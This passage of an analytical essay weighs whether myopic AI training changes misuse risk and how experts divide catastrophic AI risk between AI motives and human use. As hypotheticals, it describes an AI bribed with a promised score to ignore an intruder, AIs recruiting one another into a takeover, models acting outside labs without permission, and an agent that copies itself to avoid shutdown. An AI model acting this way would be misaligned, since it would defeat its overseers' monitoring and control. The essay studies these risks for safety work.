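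The simulated attack is the hardest case because the persistence came from the AI itself. If an episode covers the whole run, compromising the network is a goal within the episode, so even a myopic model has an incentive to pursue it for five hours. If an episode covers a single action, the model itself has no incentive to prepare for the next one. But an attacker could run it in a loop like the one that turns Scientist AI into an agent, and the model could choose each action just as skillfully.

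A real limit on ability would be harder to get around. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that less capable models could not complete this attack, but not why. The model may have lacked the endurance for a long task or the skill to find a way in, and better software could make up for a lack of endurance more easily than a lack of skill.

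## Whether myopic design raises, lowers or leaves alone the risk of misuse

Myopia alone should leave the risk of misuse about the same, because it changes an AI's goals and criminals care mostly about its abilities. But developers cannot give an AI a myopic objective without side effects. The training method may weaken some of the AI's abilities, which would make it less useful to a criminal. It may also make the AI more useful to a criminal by leaving it with no lasting goal that could set it against the person using it.

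### Less help for people short of skill or time

Misuse would fall if the AI were worse at long tasks. Suppose a fraud requires 600 hours of computer work, and the fraudster spends five minutes checking the AI's work and restarting it each time it stops. If the AI can work for ten hours at a stretch, the fraudster spends five hours on 60 restarts, but if it loses track after ten minutes, the fraudster spends 300 hours on 3,600 restarts.

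Some people would give up at that point. Others could share the work among accomplices, but any accomplice might go to the police. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is about 41%. Each restart also requires someone who can tell whether the last piece of work was good, and novices often can't.

An AI that is competent only over short horizons protects best against misuse by people who lack skill, patience or trustworthy accomplices, and much less against misuse by an intelligence agency, which has all three.

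Lower performance could also reduce misuse. MONA gives up strategies that its overseer cannot foresee, so a criminal using the model loses them too. That loss would matter to someone looking for a new kind of attack, but would make little difference to a ransomware gang using familiar methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a related point about chatbots. A model with little training in helpfulness or honesty is arguably much less dangerous, even if nobody has trained it to avoid harm. But it is also less useful to legitimate users, such as a hospital administrator trying to close security gaps.

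Neither benefit comes from the myopic objective itself. An AI whose objective covers only its next chess move can still be excellent at chess. Researchers who work on myopic training want it to reduce performance as little as possible, and the closer they get, the less of this accidental protection remains.

A myopic objective removes one kind of misuse, in which the AI starts the collaboration. An AI with long-range aims might seek out a malicious person and offer help in exchange for its freedom. A myopic AI has no use for freedom after the episode, so it has no reason to make the offer. This prevents only schemes that need the AI to start them.

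### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that work on AI safety can make misuse worse. They consider an AGI that is much better than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. If its goals differ from those its designers intended, it may take power from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal. If alignment succeeds and its goals match what some group of people want, those people gain the power instead and may misuse it catastrophically against everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the AGI alignment dilemma.

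The second half of the dilemma draws on the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a fully aligned AGI would serve its operators' wishes, however harmful. People with a near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any existing technology provides.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung share the worry but deny that it follows from the definition of alignment. An AGI is always aligned with some group, but the definition doesn't specify the group's size. If developers aligned an AGI with everyone whose interests matter morally, the group would leave out no one whose interests the AGI should consider. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough to leave humanity in charge but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Worse, it could be obedient enough to complete one disastrous order but not enough to rule out a takeover.

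Whether alignment increases misuse depends on the methods people use and who controls them. Developers commonly train chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a chatbot more likely to give a correct, usable answer to a dangerous question, while harmlessness makes it less likely to. The people who control a model can also use the same methods to give it different goals. The Anthropic researchers who introduced "constitutional AI", in which a language model replaces people as the source of feedback, acknowledged in 2022 that it would also make harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they call the matter speculative.

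Their argument counts against only some ways of making AI safer. They list research on closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, among the approaches that could reduce misalignment risk without making misuse more likely. An AI with such a goal may have less reason to seek extreme power than one with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure. A myopic objective is closed-ended in time, so it looks promising on this part of their argument.

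### Static and dynamic alignment

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish two ways an AI can be aligned with a group of people. Under *static alignment*, the AI's goals match the group's present goals, whatever the group comes to want later. Under *dynamic alignment*, the AI's goals still match the group's when the group changes its mind, perhaps because its underlying goal is to do whatever the group wants at the time.

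Suppose a government asks an AGI in January to run fair elections, and by June it wants to stay in power by fraud. A statically aligned AGI still has the January goal and will not help, while a dynamically aligned one helps with the fraud. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more sophisticated misuse. Static alignment makes such plans harder to carry out, but if the government had changed its mind for a good reason, the AGI would still pursue the old goal, and the people who set that goal might no longer be able to stop it.

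A myopic AI is partly like a dynamically aligned system and partly like a static one. Like the dynamic system, it responds in June to the June request. It has no January goal to hold on to, so it lacks the static system's reason to fight for an outdated one. But if its training taught it to refuse certain requests, that behaviour stays fixed while the tasks change, and it might refuse to help the government with fraud in either month.

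Existing training methods appear to combine two effects. Teaching a model to follow instructions prepares it to follow whatever instruction comes next, while teaching it people's preferences about its behaviour tends to fix one set of preferences. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which effect is stronger. For a myopic system, the risk of misuse depends a lot on how firmly training has fixed the limits on its behaviour, because it has no long-range purpose that could restrain it instead.

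### An AI that would resist its user

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the strongest reason to think that myopia could increase misuse. They suggest in a footnote that less agency reduces the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse. By agency they mean, roughly, pursuing fixed goals coherently and independently over long periods. A system with little agency cannot set out to resist misuse, but an AGI with agency and the goal of resisting misuse should usually succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it.

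A myopic AI has no lasting goals. Suppose someone spends a year working on a weapon and asks an AI for help every week. An AI committed to preventing such weapons might recognise the project partway through, warn the authorities and refuse all further help. A myopic AI that answered a question one week has no reason to care the next week how the answer was used.

That comparison is too favourable to the long-range AI, because it assumes that developers have made one that reliably opposes misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give several reasons to doubt that they would succeed. Training might make an AGI follow instructions well without making it equally good at recognising bad ones. Customers may not want an assistant that works against them. Many safety researchers also want AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct its goals from outside, but anyone who can do that can also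 replace those goals with worse ones.

Agency could have the opposite effect in systems less capable than AGI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that agency makes their misuse more severe, because an agent can carry out a dangerous task by itself. Agency also gives attackers more ways to interfere. Reducing the agency of such a system would then reduce the harm a criminal could do with it.

But a myopic objective does not necessarily make an AI less agentic within an episode. If one episode covered a whole attack, as it might have in the simulated network test, the AI would be as useful to a criminal as an agent and would resist misuse no more than a tool does. The worry in the footnote would then apply in full, unless something else made the AI refuse.

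To resist misuse, an AI has to protect its goals when a criminal tries to change them. If the developers made a mistake in those goals, it might protect the mistake as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that researchers usually treat this tendency as a risk factor for AI takeover, although it could make some misuse harder. They recommend studying whether it can do so without raising the risk of takeover too much. Without that research, an AI built to resist misuse would bring back much of the misalignment risk that myopia is meant to remove.

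### Recruiting an AI that wants little

A myopic AI may also be easy to win over. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out that many of the fitness-seekers he describes would take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a high score on its current task, for example, its developers can easily give it one, since a score is only a number. This gives them less to fear from the AI, but anyone else who can credibly offer the same thing can compete for its help.

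Suppose the highest possible score is 1, and an AI guarding a company's computers expects an average of 0.7 for doing its job. An intruder who hopes to take over the company's AI project promises it a score of 1 if it ignores the break-in. If the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the intruder will succeed and keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.8, which is more than the AI expects from doing its job. An AI with ambitious plans of its own would be harder to bribe, because the intruder would have to offer something that advanced those plans.

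The promise could easily be credible, because someone who had seized control of the project would give up almost nothing by assigning the promised scores. The recruiter might also be another AI, and Mallen thinks this could be an important way for AIs to cooperate in a takeover. A few AIs with ambitious goals could promise rewards to the many that only want a good score. More speculatively, an AI might help an intruder without an offer, because it expects whoever ends up in power to reward those who helped.

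Strict myopia limits what a recruiter can offer. If the AI cares only about rewards that arrive before its episode ends, a promise of reward next month gives it no reason to help. Recruitment is a greater danger with an AI that cares about the score its present action receives, even if someone enters that score much later. The AIs in a large operation also don't share a goal, so a recruiter may have to win over each one separately. Any of them might report the plan if reporting earned a better score.

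Mallen proposes that developers compete with such offers by giving the AI most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. In the example, raising the expected score for honest work from 0.7 to 0.95 would make the intruder's offer unattractive. Developers could also train copies of the AI in situations that look identical, with different people setting each copy's reward, and use only the copy trained on their own rewards. This is meant to produce an AI that ignores everyone else's incentives. The suggestions are untested, and although they address misuse by intruders, they would not stop developers from misusing the AI themselves.

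### Safe enough to release

Myopia could increase misuse even if it didn't change how much a given system helped criminals, because it might lead a developer to release a system that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between very low and very high levels of safety, where release may be worthwhile for the developer but not for society, because other people bear most of the harm. At a very low level of safety, even a selfish developer withholds the system, because a disaster would hurt the company too. At a very high level, release is good for almost everyone.

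Suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a system and lose $20 billion in a catastrophe. It will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. Society as a whole would gain $40 billion from the release but lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 2%. Suppose also that a myopic design removes all the misalignment risk, although no such design can guarantee this.

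| System | Chance of catastrophe from misalignment | Chance of catastrophe from misuse | Company's choice | Better choice for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-myopic | 55% | 5% | Keep it back | Keep it back |
| Myopic | 0% | 5% | Release it | Keep it back |
| Myopic, with better protection against misuse | 0% | 1% | Release it | Release it |

The myopic system is much safer than the non-myopic one, but it leaves society worse off because the company releases it, exposing the public to a 5% risk. The public faced no risk of misuse from the non-myopic system while it stayed in the laboratory. If the company would have released the non-myopic system anyway, perhaps because it feared a competitor, myopia would have cut the total risk from 60% to 5%. The effect of myopia on misuse therefore depends partly on what developers would have done without it.

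Guest and colleagues wrote about alignment in general, and their argument assumes that developers judge the risk fairly accurately, but a developer might misjudge it. Guest and colleagues separately warn that safety work can create a false sense of security, including when it addresses one danger and the people who decide on release overlook another. A company with good evidence that its AI would not scheme against it might treat the AI as safe in general, even though that evidence would not cover what customers might do with it.

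Their remedies change the decision about release rather than the AI itself. Regulators could require licenses for the riskiest systems and refuse a release that society should not accept. Developers could also agree in advance to give away profits above a very high threshold, so they would gain less from taking risks. If such an agreement cut the company's gain in the example from $10 billion to $800 million, the company would release a system only if the chance of catastrophe was below 4%, so it would not release the myopic system, which has a 5% risk.

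An improvement in safety can persuade a developer to give far more people access to a powerful model within months. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic first considered its Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards. Those safeguards may have been good enough to keep the public version out of the dangerous valley.

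### Refusing one request at a time

The worry that a myopic AI will not resist misuse overlooks how much an AI can prevent simply by refusing. A refusal takes one step, and developers can reward it immediately. Suppose they give the AI 1 point for helping a legitimate user, take away 20 points for helping someone cause harm, and give it nothing for refusing. If the AI thinks there is a probability *p* that a request is harmful, helping is worth

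(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 1 − 21*p*

The AI should refuse whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It does not need to care about the victims or anything that happens after its answer.

A harder problem is that a single request may reveal very little. Suppose the odds that someone asking about a certain subject is planning an attack are about 1 to 10,000, and that an attacker is five times as likely as anyone else to ask each question. After one question, the odds are 1 to 2,000, and the AI should answer. If the same person keeps asking and each question is independent evidence, the odds multiply by five each time. After three questions they are 1 to 80, and after four they are 1 to 16, which is above the threshold. An AI that could see the whole series would refuse the fourth question, but one that judged each question separately would see odds of 1 to 2,000 every time and answer them all.

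This weakness comes from a lack of memory, not from the myopic objective. A myopic objective ignores what happens after the episode, but the AI can still consider what happened before it. Developers could include a user's earlier requests with each new one, and the AI would still act only for its present reward. Users would lose some privacy, and the method would fail if the developer could not tell that the requests came from the same person.

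Developers could also give the job to a second AI that only reads a user's history and reports anything suspicious, with each report treated as one episode. Redwood Research argues that an AI that wants a reward for its own work has no straightforward reason to hide misbehaviour by the AI it monitors, since doing so could only lower its score. The argument is about monitoring other AIs, but it extends naturally to human users, who would also have to offer the monitor something to keep it from reporting them.

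A myopic AI can refuse a request and, if developers reward it for this, report it. It will not decide on its own to follow a suspect for months or quietly spoil a plan, as a long-range guardian might. That may be an advantage. With the reward above, the AI refuses when the chance of harm is only about 5%, so at the threshold 20 of every 21 people it turns away have done nothing wrong. Secretly sabotaging their work would hurt them much more than an unnecessary refusal.

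### Criminals who choose another system

If a myopic AI refuses malicious users or is too weak for their purposes, they can look for a more helpful one. This weakens the case that myopia reduces misuse, because the loss of performance protects potential victims only if malicious users cannot get a more capable system elsewhere.

The availability of other AI systems also weakens the case that myopia increases misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a crime, and 90 of them have access to another system that is equally useful and no more likely to resist. Making one developer's AI easier or harder to misuse can change the outcome for at most ten of them. If every developer adopted the same design, it could affect all 100, but a developer with harmful intentions has little reason to adopt it.

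It is unclear whether a criminal would prefer a myopic AI or a non-myopic one. An agent that can run for days saves effort, and the criminal may not care whether its goals outlast the job. But a criminal is unlikely to want an AI with strong long-term goals of its own, since these might conflict with the crime. The most attractive system would perform long tasks well, obey its user and have no other goals. This could be a myopic AI with long episodes, if its developers had not trained it to refuse, or a non-myopic AI that reliably followed its user's changing wishes.

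### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two Anthropic products show how far misuse can depend on things other than an AI's motives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. When someone asked it about certain sensitive topics, a less capable model answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards in some areas, and at first only a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

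The company has kept that arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one language model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) again states that the underlying model is the same. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, at the same price, through programmes that verify who they are.

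The difference is large for anyone doing biology. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research questions and many cybersecurity questions, and passes them to an older model. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.2 to model the protein shells of 34 harmless viruses, which some therapies use to deliver drugs, it modelled 28 accurately. The model behind Fable presumably has the same ability, but most of the public cannot use it for such work.

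Nobody has shown that this model is myopic, but the comparison holds either way because both products use the same model. What a stranger can do with it depends on the safeguards and on who may remove them. Developers could put the same safeguards around a myopic model or one with long-range goals, although a model with its own aims might have a reason to work against them.

Developers can also adjust safeguards without changing the model's goals. Anthropic set its first safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to Deutscher, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 is 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to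 block a safe request.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social arrangements affect misuse more than they affect a sudden takeover by AI. Society may have little means of stopping a sufficiently powerful AI once it tries to take over, but misuse depends at every stage on who has access to AI, what other resources they have and who is watching them. Checking customers' identities, requiring outside risk assessments and making companies liable for harm could reduce misuse without making AI takeover more likely, and might reduce the risk of both.

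We can't tell from the two Claude products how much misuse such measures prevent, because Mythos users had to pass a check first and so differ from Fable users. A low rate of misuse among Mythos users would not show that the model was safe without its safeguards. A fair test would give similar people different versions, but no responsible company would do this with its model's most dangerous abilities. Trials with harmless substitute tasks could measure part of the difference.

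## How much estimated catastrophic risk is attributed to AI motives and to human use

Few researchers have tried to estimate how much of the catastrophic risk from AI comes from the motives of AI systems and how much from human use. The most direct attempt is a 2020 survey in which specialists, on average, attributed about half of the existential risk from AI to misaligned systems and about a third to people who deliberately do harm with AI, including in war. They disagreed widely, and they answered before today's AI systems existed.

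### Five scenarios for an AI catastrophe

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Each respondent had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They then estimated the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, had been the cause.

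| Scenario | What happens | Source of the harmful goal |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | The AI |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | The AIs |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | The AIs' training |
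| War | People fight a war that becomes an existential catastrophe because of developments in AI | People |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | People |

The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI. The third does not require an AI with long-range plans, because many systems that each try to raise a measurable score could together cause it.

In the results Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published in 2021, the median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other causes was 20%. These medians add up to at most 82.5%, although the probabilities of all the causes should add up to 100%. They fall short because a median doesn't reflect how high the highest answers are. Suppose three researchers consider three scenarios, and each gives 80% to a different one and 10% to each of the others. The median for every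 scenario is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%, while the averages are 33.3% each and add up to 100%.

Researchers in the survey attributed an average of 15% to 18% of the risk to each of the five scenarios and 25% to other causes. By these averages, the three misalignment scenarios account for 45% to 54% of the risk, war and misuse together for 30% to 36%, and misuse alone for 15% to 18%. The averages can add up to slightly more than 100% because researchers were asked to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The median researcher's total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%.

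These are median estimates, and the researchers disagreed strongly. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, yet 89% of the researchers gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty). 69% said they now thought the superintelligence scenario was less likely than when they entered the field.

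The researchers also differed on how large the total risk was. A commentary on the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, reports a median of about 10% for an AI-related catastrophe, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. Because the answers vary so much, averaging the share of risk each researcher assigns to a cause can give a different result from averaging the probabilities. Suppose one researcher thinks AI has a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and attributes four fifths of that risk to misaligned AI and the rest to human use. Another thinks the chance is 2% and attributes all of it to human use. Averaging their shares attributes 40% of the risk to misaligned AI. Averaging their probabilities gives a 16% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and a 5% chance from human use, which attributes 76% of the risk to misaligned AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett averaged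 shares, so a researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely counts as much as one who thinks it nearly certain.

### Newer surveys that come close

No later survey of human experts appears to have divided existential risk this way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components for its economic model and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate any of them.

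The nearest recent equivalent is a survey of AI systems. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and what the most likely cause would be. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, competitive pressure for 10%, and malicious use for 0% after rounding.

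Each model could choose only one cause, so these results could understate the risk the models assigned to malicious use. A model that put 40% of the risk on loss of control and 35% on malicious use would have counted entirely towards loss of control. The answers are also poor evidence of the actual risk. Kauk thinks they probably echo what people have written, including expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

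In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in the existential risk field asked 59 of them where the field should direct more effort. Forty-three wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to establish a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards less work on misaligned AI taking over. The question was about priorities, so a respondent could think misaligned AI the greater danger and still want the next researcher to work on human takeover, because fewer people work on it. One critic of the survey also pointed out that the organisers had invited a fairly like-minded group.

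### Estimates of one part of the risk

Other researchers have estimated the risk from AI motives or from human use separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that predates *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The estimate multiplies six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

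0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk from power-seeking AI combines six probabilities. The first two are the chances that people will be able to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is the chance that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are the chances that some of these systems will seek power in very harmful ways, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Neither figure includes deliberate misuse, so neither can be used to work out what share of all catastrophic risk from AI comes from AI motives.

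In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that about 10 percentage points of this came from AI, and Ord's AI figure was specifically for unaligned systems. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about one in 30, or 3.3 percentage points. These two figures do not divide AI risk three to one between AI motives and human use, because people could engineer a pandemic without AI and could also use AI to do permanent harm in other ways, such as by establishing a dictatorship.

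In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. The specialists estimated that combining safeguards on AI models with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

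If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the original rate, 14% with the more capable AI, and 4% with both that AI and the safeguards. The specialists therefore expected measures that have nothing to do with an AI's motives to remove most of the added danger. But their estimates depend on how much skill on a written test helps someone in a laboratory, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices doing laboratory work. An epidemic of this size would also be far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so comparing the 1.5% with Carlsmith's 5% would not show which danger is greater.

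### What AI researchers worry about

Katja Grace and colleagues published the field's best-known survey in 2024. It covered 2,778 AI researchers, most of whom did not specialise in safety. In one version of a question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to Kauk, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

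The question did not specify a cause, so a researcher who feared a rogue AI and one who feared a dictator with an obedient AI could both have answered 5%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, criticised speculation about extinction that did not specify a mechanism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the same article, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already feared extinction, and doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. In another part of the survey, more than half of the researchers thought that each of six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality,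 justified substantial or extreme concern. People could cause these three with an AI that had no long-range goals.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event, three times the mean among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, the wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced since the researchers were surveyed.

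*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) helps explain why experts might divide the risk so differently. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

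Someone who expects AI to remain a tool cannot see much danger in its motives, so they must attribute most catastrophic risk to people, accidents or competition. For someone in the other cluster, misaligned AI can easily account for most of the risk. A figure of about half for the whole field may therefore be an average of two opposed views. More than three quarters of Field's respondents nevertheless agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten of the respondents worked in AI safety, so the survey cannot establish how common each view is.

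People surveyed about their present worries tend to put human use well ahead of AI motives. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 10% named misuse. In a 2026 survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, 72% of respondents ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States.

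In the first of these surveys, however, respondents compared harms of very different sizes. "Malicious use" includes ordinary voice-cloning fraud, while the alternative was a threat to all of humanity. A researcher could reasonably worry most about fraud, because it happens every day, and still think misaligned AI is more likely than malicious use to cause extinction.

### Counts of risks and estimates of mass harm

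Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risk descriptions from published work. They record whether each entry describes harm caused by people or by AI. In the first version, they classed 51% of the entries as caused by AI and 34% as caused by humans, but these are shares of entries rather than of estimated risk.

These percentages show how often papers discuss each risk, not how likely it is. If twenty papers warn about biased hiring software and one warns about an engineered pandemic, the repository may have twenty times as many entries for biased hiring, but that doesn't make it twenty times as likely or as harmful. "Caused by AI" can also include simple malfunctions, in which the AI isn't pursuing a harmful goal.

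MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a later survey by the researchers behind the repository and colleagues in Australia. They asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to estimate probabilities for 24 risks over the following five years. The specialists answered in several rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method.

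Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that specialists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21% from weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm, and at about 17% from AI misalignment. The estimate for human use is therefore slightly higher, but the uncertainty on that figure alone ranged from about 15% to 27.5%. Different specialists also rated different risks, since each answered only about areas they knew well.

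These percentages also can't be added up to find each category's share of the risk. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warn against combining them into one figure, because the categories overlap and the probabilities are not independent. For example, a separate category for dangerous capabilities, which scored 21.5%, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and malfunctions. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong to both that category and the one for weapons.

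### How the definition of catastrophe changes the shares

The MIT study also used "catastrophic" differently from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. MIT FutureTech, which led the study, defined it as more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion, or a total surveillance state. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

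A lower threshold for what counts as a catastrophe will probably increase the share of risk that comes from human use. Governments and hospitals could still respond after a terrorist killed two million people, but nobody could recover if an AI took permanent control. Suppose misuse causes mass death in 40 of 1,000 possible futures and misaligned AI does so in 15. Suppose also that humanity never recovers in two of the misuse cases and ten of the misalignment cases. Misuse then accounts for 73% of the mass-death disasters but only 17% of the existential ones.

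This pattern may not hold for every kind of misuse. A small group with obedient AI could establish a dictatorship that never ended, which would be an existential catastrophe even if few people died. Everyday talk about "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, makes such comparisons harder. Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or loss of control over society.

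Clarke, Carlier and Schuett kept war separate from misuse, although they defined the war scenario as one in which people's deliberate actions were the immediate cause of the catastrophe. Counting war as human use doubles that category's average share from roughly 15% to roughly 30%. But a war that begins because governments misread one another or fear losing an advantage may be closer to structural risk.

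Their definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader asked whether that included a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented, had anyone built it. The survey's organisers said they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear to respondents. A researcher who thought of such cases would probably have attributed more of the risk to war or other causes, and less to misaligned AI.

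Studies could also count careless use as either misuse or misalignment. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* counts reckless deployment as misuse, along with intentional harm. If a company released a misaligned AI without testing it properly, one study could therefore add the risk to its misuse total and another to its misalignment total.

Some of the most plausible disasters may have no main cause. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak considers several ways the arrival of AGI could end badly, including catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI and a few people gaining too much power. He guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a "hot mess" that combined many of these. In one example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack using AI leads the government to keep the best models secret,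 and rumours about those models push the United States and China towards war. Some of the rumours start because misaligned models act outside their laboratories without permission.

Misuse and misalignment both contribute to that war, but neither would cause it alone. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents may have had similar cases in mind, since "other scenarios" received the highest median.

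### When a person and an AI both cause the harm

Even with agreed definitions, some cases can count as both misuse and loss of control. Suppose a militia leader tells an AI agent to shut down a country's power grid and keep it down by any means, and then goes into hiding. For three months the agent steals money, rents computers and copies itself so that nobody can stop it. Researchers who classify cases by who set the goal will call this misuse, but those who classify them by who chose the steps may call it loss of control. The agent fits both definitions in Kauk's survey, where malicious use included deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents and loss of control included power-seeking AI.

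In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) gives an example of a catastrophe in which nobody is malicious. Bob can buy an AI that will make his business thrive. He suspects that if enough people buy such systems, AI will control everything within a few hundred years. He buys one anyway, as people buy petrol cars despite climate change. Eventually the AI systems use all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century businesses nominally successful. This looks like misuse because Bob chose it knowingly, but the strange goal was the AI's. It was also an accident from the perspective of lawmakers who never meant to leave the decision to Bob. Grace argues that this would be a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

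Some catastrophes could require both a misaligned AI and a malicious person, so it is misleading to force the shares attributed to each to add up to 100%. Suppose that out of 100 possible catastrophes, 40 require only a misaligned AI, 30 require only a malicious person, and 30 require both. Misaligned motives are then necessary in 70% of cases and malicious people in 60%, for a total of 130%. If survey respondents have to name a single main cause, they must assign each of the 30 shared cases to either AI motives or human use. The share attributed to AI motives can then be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how they assign those cases.

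### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo, whose essay on myopic training questioned its benefits, thinks researchers should stop dividing threats into misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to go and do something by itself. After that, a misused agent would look much like a misaligned one. They would differ only in how they started, and Ngo doubts that threats should be classified on that basis.

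The technical defences are also similar. A company needs to monitor its AI systems for misalignment and its users for misuse, and can do much of both with the same equipment. Detecting an AI that suddenly abandons its apparent goals is like detecting one in which someone has planted a hidden trigger. An AI that sends another AI a message to make it misbehave poses much the same technical problem as a person who words a request to get round an AI's safeguards.

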